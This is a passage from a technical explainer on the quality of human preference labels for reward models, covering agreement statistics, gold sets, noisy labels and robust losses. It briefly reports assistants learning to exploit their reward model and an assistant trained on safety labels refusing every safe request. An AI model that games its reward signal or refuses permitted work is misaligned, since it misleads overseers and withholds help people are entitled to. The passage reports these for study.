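| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33 |

The second pair of raters has higher raw agreement than the first but a lower kappa, because they agreed mostly on answers that both passed. Out of 100 answers, both raters passed 84 and both marked 4 as harmful, while each marked another 6 as harmful that the other passed. They therefore agreed on only a quarter of the 16 answers that at least one of them thought were harmful. If the developer cares mainly about harmful answers, the 88% raw agreement greatly overstates how well the raters agree on them.

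Kappa can mislead too. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when assistants should use what they remember about a user, one rater accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet kappa was 0, because raters who accept pairs at those rates would agree that often by chance. The raters hadn't done badly, but the sample contained almost nothing to disagree about, so it couldn't show whether they would recognise a bad pair. A developer should publish raw agreement, kappa and the counts together, and test rare categories on a batch with many examples of them.

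Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who judged the same items, and Fleiss' kappa does so for larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when different people label different items, when some labels are missing or when the number of labels per item varies. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can weight large differences on a scale more heavily than small ones. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) used alpha because around 10 to 15 people worked on each dataset, and a second round of labelling roughly doubled the number of labels per item.

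### Agreement rates for assistant data

Boudoua and colleagues call a kappa of 0.6 acceptable and generally recommend at least 0.8. When raters choose between two answers and pick each side equally often, a kappa of 0.8 requires them to agree on 90% of pairs. Agreement in published preference data has often been well below that.

| Year | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (history) | OpenAI's summary raters with each other | 72% |
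| 2020 (history) | OpenAI's researchers with each other, on summaries | 73% |
| 2022 (history) | Anthropic's crowdworkers with its researchers | 63% |
| 2022 (history) | InstructGPT's training raters with each other | 72.6% |
| 2022 (history) | Other raters hired to check InstructGPT | 77.3% |
| 2025 | Dsouza and Kovatchev's students | Weighted kappa 0.43 |
| 2025 | NVIDIA's raters for HelpSteer3-Preference | Weighted kappa 0.89 |

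The InstructGPT figures, from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.45 to 0.55 if nobody records a tie. NVIDIA's figure is far higher, and Wang and colleagues found values above 0.8 in every part of the dataset. But NVIDIA's figure isn't directly comparable with the percentages. Its weighting squares the distance between labels, so a three-step gap counts nine times as much as a one-step gap, and a disagreement between "slightly better" and "better" lowers the score very little. The team also left pairs it considered invalid out of the released data.

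Agreement also depends on which pairs the developer chooses and whether raters discuss them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reports that the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. A developer could therefore raise its published agreement figure without changing its guidelines, by picking easier pairs or letting raters talk before they answer.

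### Selecting and training raters

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters with four tests. Candidates flagged sensitive content, ranked answers, wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The first two tests had soft cut-offs of 75% agreement with the researchers, and the third had a cut-off of 6 out of 7 for quality, but OpenAI made the final choice subjectively.

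The 77.3% in the table comes from raters who did not go through this screening. They agreed with each other more often than the screened raters did, so selecting people who agree with the researchers doesn't guarantee that they will agree among themselves. But OpenAI also used the screening to find people who were good at spotting harm to different groups, and agreement between raters is a poor measure of whether it succeeded.

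Calibration training teaches new raters how the owners apply the guidelines. OpenAI's summary raters completed a paid course on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these OpenAI immediately showed them which summary the researchers had picked and why. OpenAI kept the people who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

To measure the effect of training, developers have to test trainees on items they haven't seen. For *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, 12 trainees labelled 34 remarks each. They matched the reference labels 65.4% of the time at first, and 92.3% after they had looked at the reference and revised their work. The paper warns against reading the second figure as independent agreement. It shows that trainees could follow corrections, but developers would need a new set of remarks to show that the trainees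 had learned the rules.

### Agreement on the wrong rule

The easiest way to raise agreement is to make a rule simpler and worse. Suppose the owners of the guideline about short answers have decided which answer is right for each of 100 pairs. The shorter answer is right in 60 of them, and each rater using the full rule independently makes the right choice 85% of the time.

| Guideline | Raters agree with each other | Raters make the right choice |
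|---|---|---|
| "Prefer the shorter answer" | 100% | 60% |
| "Prefer the shorter answer if both are correct and equally complete" | About 75% | 85% |

Kappa would be 1 under the simple rule, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. Anyone who compared the two guidelines on agreement alone would choose the simple rule, even though it produces 40 wrong labels in every 100.

Something similar happened with a benchmark on changes in government policy. For *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026), experts compared pairs of Chinese government directives, one earlier and one later. They decided whether the two were related and, if so, whether the later one continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier policy. In a blind check of 119 pairs, two coders agreed with each other on whether directives were related 88.2% of the time (kappa 0.73), but each agreed with the original gold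 labels on only about 43% to 45% of pairs.

The cause was a change in the guidelines. The gold labels were based on an early version, which told coders to mark directives as unrelated only if their subjects were clearly different. The coders followed the final version, which counted directives as related only if both belonged to the same programme or initiative.

Chang and colleagues responded with a training packet containing a guide to the disputed boundary, 90 worked pairs with earlier labels and written reasons, and a blind test of 30 new pairs for coders to take before and after training. They report results only from after training, so the results don't show how much the packet helped. Two new coders agreed with each other on whether directives were related in 25 of the 30 pairs, but one matched the gold labels on only 15 pairs and the other on 16. Across all five categories, they agreed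 with each other on 20 pairs, while one matched the gold labels on 5 and the other on 4.

These results exaggerate the conflict somewhat, because Chang and colleagues deliberately filled the test with disputed pairs. The reported kappa of 0 between each coder and the gold labels on relatedness also means little. The gold labels called all 30 pairs related, and kappa is always 0 when one side uses a single label, as in the PairPref check. Even so, the training had clearly taught two people to apply the same boundary. Somebody still had to look at the pairs to decide whether that boundary was right. A later review changed three of the test's gold labels to "unrelated", the label both coders had already given those pairs.

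Results from AI graders show even more clearly that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023), an older study of four text datasets, two runs of ChatGPT agreed 91% of the time, and 97% when the researchers turned down the setting that controls randomness. Turning it down makes a model more repeatable but doesn't teach it anything. Trained people agreed 79% of the time. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was only 0.36.

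### The gold set during full labelling

A gold set lets the developer compare raters with the settled answers as well as with each other. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that gold pairs should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary work. They describe a careless rater as someone who judges some pairs properly and guesses on the rest. If a gold pair's answer is uncertain, a mismatch could come from a careful rater's judgment as well as from a guess.

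Suppose a rater guesses on half of the pairs, and the gold set has 20:

| Share of careful raters who pick the gold answer | Careful rater's expected score | Half-guessing rater's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 14.5 |
| 70% | 14 | 12 |

The gap between the careful and careless raters is wide enough to notice on the near-certain pairs, but on the disputed pairs luck could easily put the careless rater ahead. In experiments with paid participants, Liu and colleagues found that their gold questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to click a particular option.

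Some raters are much less reliable than one who guesses half the time. One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they had chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. A rater who chose at random would match about 10 of the 20 gold pairs, and one who always picked the worse answer would match almost none.

Pairs with a near-certain answer help a developer find careless labellers, but they are poor tests of difficult rules because nobody disputes them. The developer also needs some hard cases that the scheme's owners have decided and explained. It should score these separately so that it doesn't mistake an honest misreading of a rule for carelessness.

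OpenAI's 2020 project drew 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool and showed raters cases where they had disagreed. Such feedback is important. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), one of 20 experts interviewed about labels for self-driving cars described teams repeating mistakes because nobody told them about earlier ones. But once a rater has seen the answer to a gold pair, that pair no longer tests them, so the gold set needs regular additions.

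The OpenAI researchers also checked for drift, a gradual change in what raters prefer. Most batches included some comparisons between summaries by the same early model and summaries by people. Since the summaries always came from these two sources, if raters had started to choose the model's more often, their standards would probably have changed. The rate at which they chose the model's summaries stayed roughly constant.

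### Asking the same rater twice

A developer can also show a rater an old pair again, with the first choice hidden, to measure directly how consistent the rater is. Comparing raters with each other can't separate differences of opinion from inconsistent judgement. Repeating a pair is sometimes the only check available. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged answers that drew on their own personal memories, so nobody else could say which answer they should have preferred.

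Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again:

| First judgement | Same answer preferred again |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

If ties are ignored, people who give their usual answer 80% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise would agree with themselves 68% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The researchers reasonably kept only the "much better" pairs for their main tests, although with so few repeats the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Ghafouri and colleagues also found raters contradicting themselves in two widely used preference datasets.

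If a rater's standards shift in the first week and stay there, their answers to items repeated after that will look consistent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that such a shift may affect many raters at once, because people who spend weeks reading about abuse or self-harm may come to favour answers that comfort the user immediately and without reservation. Raters working under the same conditions might shift together and still agree with one another.

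The proposal includes a calculation with made-up but plausible values. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and those raters are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points. When raters would otherwise split evenly between two answers, this gives the comforting one a lead of 0.12 in the reward model's scores. The lead is small, but the same bias would recur across every conversation of that type, and collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove it.

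A developer could test for the effect by controlling for topic, model and guidelines, then checking whether raters' choices change with the share of distressing prompts they have recently seen, the length of the session and the time since their last break. If choices stay stable, the hypothesis loses support. Nobody has yet shown the effect in preference raters, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators. Still, a developer that already repeats questions could place some repeats late in a shift at almost no extra cost.

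### Raters who secretly use AI

High agreement can also mean that several raters are pasting their work into the same chatbot. One contractor told Cox that people lose their jobs over this "all the time". Mercor, a company that hires people for this kind of work, said its contracts ban the use of language models and that it removes workers when it confirms they have used one.

The internal instructions Cox saw tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work. Signs of AI use include repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and tasks finished very quickly. Reviewers may not use AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable, and they may not tell contractors what made them suspicious. Withholding the reasons makes cheating harder to disguise, but it must also make a false accusation hard to answer.

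Most of these signs appear only in what labellers write. If a labeller just picks A or B, the developer has nothing to inspect except how long the choice took. That is a good reason to ask for a sentence of explanation, even if the developer never trains on it.

Ordinary gold pairs are weak protection against raters who use a chatbot, because a chatbot will usually get pairs with a near-certain label right. For a better test, the developer can give candidate pairs to several chatbots without the guidelines and keep some that they get wrong, such as pairs where the short answer is better under the guidelines but the chatbots choose the long one. A rater who has read the guidelines should pass, while one who pastes only the prompt and the two answers into a chatbot will tend to fail. A rater who also pastes in the guidelines may still pass, so the developer needs to look at timing and written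 reasons as well.

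## What inconsistent labels do to the reward model

Even after a developer removes careless raters and those who paste their work into a chatbot, the remaining raters will disagree about many pairs. How much this harms the reward model depends on why they disagree.

### Why raters disagree

Suppose a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 53 words long and the other is 356, and two raters pick different winners. One rater may have misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, which is random error. The raters may like different amounts of detail, which is a real difference of view. Or the task may be ambiguous. The prompt doesn't say whether the user wants a quick opinion or a buying guide, so each rater may have imagined a different user.

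A developer can often tell a rater's mistake from a difference in taste by showing raters the pair again and having them summarise the request. The distinction matters because adding raters can correct for a mistake but can't resolve a difference in taste.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, took the necklace example from MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. They called a pair contested if raters picked different winners and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, where they also included pairs that NVIDIA had left out of the public release because of high disagreement. They then read random samples of contested pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten sources in four classes:

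| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
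| Refusals | An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. Length was the most common cause in both datasets. Errors in the answers, which some raters miss or take less seriously, accounted for a much smaller share.

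Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not rater error. This is plausible, but their method can't detect accidental mistakes. They inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, and almost every pair differs in length or format in some way that could explain a disagreement. Random error may therefore be more common than the table indicates.

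### Contested pairs that look settled

Developers commonly take a majority vote before training, which gives a 3–1 split the same label as a unanimous vote. To study the effect on reward models, Zhang and colleagues trained several from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. An assistant trained on those scores would learn the contested preference almost as strongly as the agreed one.

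The researchers also tested whether a small score difference could identify contested pairs. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random contested pair has a smaller score difference than a random pair annotators agreed on, so guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models got between 0.44 and 0.49.

Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's didn't help. This is a little surprising, because the Bradley–Terry loss favours a small difference between the two answers' scores when raters are split. But the reward model has to predict from the text alone whether a new pair will divide people, and it can't mark an answer as divisive because it gives each answer only a single score.

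Using an AI grader doesn't avoid the problem. The grader in the study picked a winner about as often in MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed (73.8%) as in pairs where they agreed (73.1%). When raters had split over whether the assistant should comply or refuse, the grader chose the answer that complied 68% of the time. A developer whose policy is to refuse such requests would therefore get a worse result from this grader for following that policy.

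### The arithmetic of random flips

Random error is easier to analyse than a difference of view. Let $p$ be the share of raters who would prefer the better answer if nobody slipped, and let $e$ be the share of labels that flip by accident. A label favours the better answer if the rater preferred it and the label didn't flip, or if the rater preferred the other answer and the label did flip:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

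With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the observed share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. The reward model's best-fitting score difference is the logarithm of the odds, so the better answer's lead falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

| Labels that flip | Labels for the better answer | Its score lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
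| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The better answer stays ahead until half the labels flip. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows why:

$$p_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $e$ is below one half, the factor $1-2e$ is positive, so the observed majority is on the same side as the true one.

This holds only on average, and in a small category, most labels can easily favour the less preferred answer by chance. Suppose a developer has 25 labels on a rare kind of request, and 60% of careful raters would prefer one type of answer. Even without flips, most of the labels will favour the other type about 15% of the time. With 30% of labels flipped, this rises to about 34%. For close preferences like this one, a flip rate of $e$ means the developer needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to be equally sure which type raters prefer.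 That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 6.25 times at 30%.

Flips also limit how far apart two scores can be. If every careful rater would reject an answer but 20% of labels are flipped, the answer is still preferred in a fifth of the labels and scores only 1.39 points below the alternative. At the same flip rate, an answer that nine in ten careful raters would reject scores 1.05 points below. The reward model then barely distinguishes an answer that everyone finds unacceptable from one that most people dislike.

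*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the usual flip rate in real data at 5% to 20%, while *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) says it may exceed 20%. Agreement rates suggest a similar figure. If every pair had one right answer and raters erred independently at rate $e$, two raters would agree $(1-e)^2 + e^2$ of the time. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters would then mean that about 16% of labels were wrong. The true rate of accidental error is probably lower, since some of those raters must have held different views.

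### Experiments with flipped labels

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels on purpose in four public datasets, trained reward models on them, and measured how often the models picked the preferred answer in held-out pairs. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept when they flipped 30% of the labels:

| Reward model | Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
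|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

The paper describes performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. This overstates the model's tolerance for wrong labels, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. Suppose a model's best accuracy is 70%, which is 20 points better than guessing. If it keeps 95% of that accuracy, it gets 66.5% of pairs right and retains most of its advantage. If it keeps 78.9%, it gets about 55% right and loses about three-quarters of the advantage.

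As more labels were flipped, the models' confidence fell before their accuracy did. The probability they gave to the preferred answer moved towards 50%, and this happened at lower flip rates with the Anthropic and LMSYS datasets than with the other two. Shen, Sharma and Qin suspect that Anthropic's labels were noisier to begin with. This explanation fits the formula, because the factors for separate rounds of flips multiply. If 20% of labels are already wrong and a researcher flips 30% at random, the combined factor is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the same as for flipping 38% of the labels in a dataset with no errors.

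Flipping labels improved one measure of quality, calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 with no flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped, probably because the noise made an overconfident model less confident. A model that gives every answer a 50% chance can have no calibration error and still be useless, so a lower calibration error doesn't show that the labels are better.

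*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar gap between accuracy and confidence on Anthropic's data. With 30% of labels flipped, DeBERTa, a small model, still picked the preferred answer more than 61% of the time. But flipping 16.3% halved its average score lead, compared with 32.6% for a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. The formula predicts that the lead will halve at about 19% when $p$ is 0.9, and at no more than 25% for any $p$. It therefore fits the small model quite well, but halving the larger model's lead took more flipped labels than the formula predicts.

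Flipping half the labels removed all information about preferences, but the reward model's scores still followed the length of the answers. A developer therefore can't assume that contradictory labels cancel out and leave the reward model neutral.

Lower confidence matters because the assistant trains on the scores. By the DPO formula, a lead of $d$ points multiplies the starting model's odds of writing the better answer instead of the worse one by $\exp(d/\beta)$. If $\beta$ is 1, a lead of 2.20 multiplies the odds by 9, but a lead of 1.05 multiplies them by only 2.8. If raters flipped labels equally often on every topic, a developer could correct for this by lowering $\beta$. But if raters mislabel 5% of cooking questions and 30% of legal ones, the assistant learns the legal preferences more weakly, and no single value of $\beta$ corrects both.

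### Why errors in one direction are worse

Suppose 100 raters compare a short answer with a longer one. Suppose also that 70 of them would choose the short answer if they followed the guidelines, but 28 of the 100 labels are wrong. The errors might be random, or they might all come from raters who should have chosen the short answer but were impressed by the longer one.

| | Short answer chosen | Its score lead |
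|---|---|---|
| No errors | 70 | +0.85 |
| 28 random flips | About 59 | +0.36 |
| 28 errors in favour of the long answer | 42 | −0.32 |

Random flips occur in both directions, so they pull the split towards 50–50 but not past it, while errors in one direction can reverse the ranking of the two responses. Collecting more labels from the same raters then makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking. Held-out pairs won't reveal the mistake, because the same raters labelled them. This is why Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about strain that shifts many raters' standards together. Such a bias can remain after the reward model is trained, and further training can amplify it.

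Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment in which labels for preference strength were corrupted. When the labels were shifted consistently, accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy to 80.4%, and replacing half lowered it to 75.7%. Consistent shifts probably do little harm because a rater who writes "much better" wherever others write "better" still picks the same winner. The dangerous errors change the winner and depend on some feature of the answers, such as length.

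Accidental errors also tend to depend on the pair, because raters find close pairs harder to judge. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tested its training methods with both uniform and pair-dependent noise. Results declined as more labels were flipped uniformly, but the methods held up when the flips fell mostly on close pairs. This makes sense, since the correct score difference for a close pair is small anyway. The formula assumes uniform flips, so it may overstate the harm from accidental errors.

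### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' self-contradictions have a direction, even though they look like random error. They studied two datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale: PRISM, in which people rated chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful a request was. They used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more.

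By this definition, the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. For example, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to nearly the same request in different words.

But different scores for similar prompts are not inconsistent if one answer is better than the other. Of 136 inconsistent pairs that the researchers examined in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers.

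The PluriHarms figure of 36.7% rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of those pairs differed in meaning. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records grades, and the second asked about pupils' personal details more broadly. A rater who found the second request 20 points more harmful would have counted as inconsistent. For the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. These are better estimates of how often raters contradict themselves, and they are still high.

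The finding that 18.6% of majority verdicts flip once inconsistent raters are removed uses a different measure of consistency. It compares how much each rater's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Including the less consistent half therefore makes the combined verdicts more permissive, which random noise wouldn't do.

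This measure has the same weakness as the first. A rater who distinguishes innocent questions about privacy from dangerous ones will vary more within the theme than a rater who finds them all alarming. Some raters who look inconsistent may have been more discerning.

The 18.6% may also be too high. The researchers simulated votes by five raters at a time. Their appendix lists 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the dataset has 150 prompts, the two counts together come to about 18.7% of verdicts, which is close to the published figure, and removing the less consistent half changed only about 11%.

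Developers probably can't avoid inconsistent labels by recruiting different people, because age, education, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that this adds 5% to 10% to the cost of labelling.

### From the reward model to the assistant

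Reward models can be inconsistent too. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with pairs of similar prompts that need different answers, such as what RAM stands for in computing and what ROM stands for. A consistent reward model should score each prompt's own answer above the other prompt's answer. Models with 7 billion parameters did so only 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Three of the researchers were right 82.8% of the time when they judged 100 examples by majority vote.

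The researchers then trained two assistants on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The first learned from an ordinary reward model, and the second from a reward model made more consistent by extra training on contrasting prompts. People compared the assistants' answers to 500 questions. They preferred the second assistant 42.2% of the time and the first 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. The second assistant also had a higher average usefulness rating (57.8% versus 50.9%), but factuality was nearly the same (50.0% versus 49.1%).

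The inconsistency therefore seems to carry over to the assistant, although the extra training may also have improved the reward model in other ways. The study didn't vary the quality of the labels, so it can't show that contradictory labels make a reward model inconsistent in this way.

When Shen, Chen and colleagues made reward models more consistent, the models' accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs hardly changed. A developer that checks only this accuracy could therefore miss inconsistency. Testing the model on a few hundred contrasting prompts as well would take little extra work.

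### Majority votes and soft labels

Majority voting works well against random error. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. But if the raters hold different views, voting discards the minority view and makes a 3–2 split look certain.

A soft label keeps the split. If $q$ is the share of raters who chose the first answer and $d$ is that answer's lead in score, the loss becomes:

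$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-d)$$

The loss on a soft label is lowest when $\sigma(d) = q$, where $d$ is the preferred response's lead in reward score and $q$ is the share of raters who chose it, so the target lead for a 4–1 vote is 1.39 points. Training on each rater's label separately has the same effect, except that it gives more weight to pairs with more raters. A soft label still doesn't distinguish a rater's mistake from a real objection, because both reduce the target lead by the same amount.

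### Dropping contested pairs

A developer can instead remove the pairs that raters disagree about. This would discard 39% of MultiPref by Zhang and colleagues' definition of disagreement. None of the studies here trained otherwise identical reward models with and without those pairs, so the overall effect of removing them is unclear.

Dropping contested pairs would remove more data on some topics than on others. A fifth of the contested pairs in MultiPref involved two kinds of refusal, and developers tend to need clear preferences about those. Without these pairs, the reward model has to extrapolate from other topics and may well rely on something like response length. It seems better to show such pairs to the people responsible for the guidelines, so they can decide what the rule should be, and to drop only those where the choice doesn't matter.

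### Noise-corrected losses

If a developer knows how often labels flip, it can correct the loss. One version, robust DPO, combines the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ is the ordinary loss with the labels as recorded, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ is the loss with the labels swapped. Averaging over many random flips cancels the terms for the wrong label and leaves the loss that clean labels would have given.

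With a flip rate of 20%, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the opposite label gets −0.33. At 40%, the weights are 3 and −2, so the correction also magnifies chance patterns in the data. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and the method fails because the denominator is zero.

The correction assumes that every minority label is an accident. Suppose 74% of raters prefer one answer and the other 26% sincerely disagree. If the developer sets $e$ to 0.2, the corrected loss treats the pair as a 90–10 split, because (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9. The correction would then remove most of the sincere disagreement from the data.

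It also assumes that all pairs have the same flip rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) introduces FA-DPO, which estimates a separate rate for each pair from features such as length. Researchers compared it with ordinary DPO and several corrected losses while increasing the share of flipped labels. Accuracy fell sharply for all the older methods, especially uncorrected ones such as DPO, and FA-DPO did best at every level of noise. The comparison probably overstates its advantage, because the researchers knew the true flip rates and the flips depended on features of the pair, as FA-DPO assumes. Real raters may make mistakes that no simple feature predicts.

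### Predicting a spread as well as a score

Other reward models predict how much people will disagree about an answer. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe the usual approach, which gives each answer an average score $r$ and a spread $s$. The probability that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is then:

$$P(1 \text{ preferred}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

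The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the same role as the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. Doubling every score and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so preference pairs can't determine how large the spreads are.

Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra yes/no labels for each answer, called anchors, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 50% chance of passing the high one. Only an average score of 1 and a spread of 2 give those percentages.

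They compared this method with majority votes, soft labels and a plain model of score and spread. These are the RewardBench results for reward models built on small and larger Llama models:

| Training method | MultiPref, 1 billion | MultiPref, 8 billion | HelpSteer2, 1 billion | HelpSteer2, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58.6% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 85.1% |
| Soft labels | 44.7% | 72.6% | 72.2% | 87.1% |
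| Score and spread | 48.1% | 78.3% | 68.7% | 88.2% |
| Score and spread, with anchors | 67.0% | 82.9% | 74.9% | 88.0% |

Training on soft labels worked better than training on the majority vote for the larger models, but worse for the smaller ones. The evidence for soft labels is stronger when judged by the models' confidence. On MultiPref, the larger model's average loss was 0.90 when trained on majority votes and 0.58 when trained on soft labels. Giving every answer a 50% chance would result in a loss of 0.69. The majority-vote model did worse than that because it was confident about so many wrong answers.

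The difference also appeared when the researchers used these scores to train small assistants by reinforcement learning. Assistants trained with the majority-vote model or the plain score-and-spread model learned to exploit it, and their quality soon fell. Quality remained stable with the anchored models. The researchers measured quality with another reward model, so people might have judged the results differently.

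The anchors clearly helped, but perhaps not because they let the model represent disagreement. In the version shown in the table, they came from Skywork, an existing reward model that scores 93.1% on the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may have come from copying a better model. The researchers didn't check this by testing an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same extra labels.

Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training their spread models on raters' own labels. One of these models picked winners as accurately as a Bradley–Terry model. The spread models trained on the full range of raters' labels detected contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65. That is high enough to help a developer choose which pairs to send to more raters, but too low to justify discarding pairs automatically.

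## Tracing a fault in the assistant back to its labels

Even correct and consistent labels can produce a bad assistant. OpenAI trained an assistant on raters' safety labels to compare with Rule-Based Rewards. The first version refused every safe request in the test, although nothing suggests that the raters had made many mistakes. A developer who finds a fault like this has to work out whether the labels caused it, and which ones, before paying anyone to fix them.

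### The procedure

1. Reproduce the fault on a fixed set of prompts that never enters the training data. Include some prompts where the same behaviour would be right.
2. Write a good answer and a faulty answer to each prompt, and compare their scores from the reward model.
3. In the preference data, count how often the faulty behaviour won and how often it lost, separately for each category of request. Also count the prompts where none of the answers showed it.
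4. Reread the instruction that raters were following when they judged those answers.
5. Repair the data.
6. Retrain the reward model and repeat step 2. If the scores are now right, retrain the assistant and repeat step 1.

Developers compare scores early because doing so takes little compute and no new training. If the faulty answer scores about as high as the good one, the reward model has learned the wrong thing, and the labels are the most likely cause. If the good answer scores clearly higher, the cause is probably elsewhere. With DPO, a developer can instead check how training changed the probability of each answer.

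The assistant's behaviour also varies from one point in reinforcement learning to the next, so Mu and colleagues averaged their results over five saved versions from near the end of each run. A developer who tests only one version before and after a repair could easily mistake chance variation for an improvement.

### The assistant that refused everything

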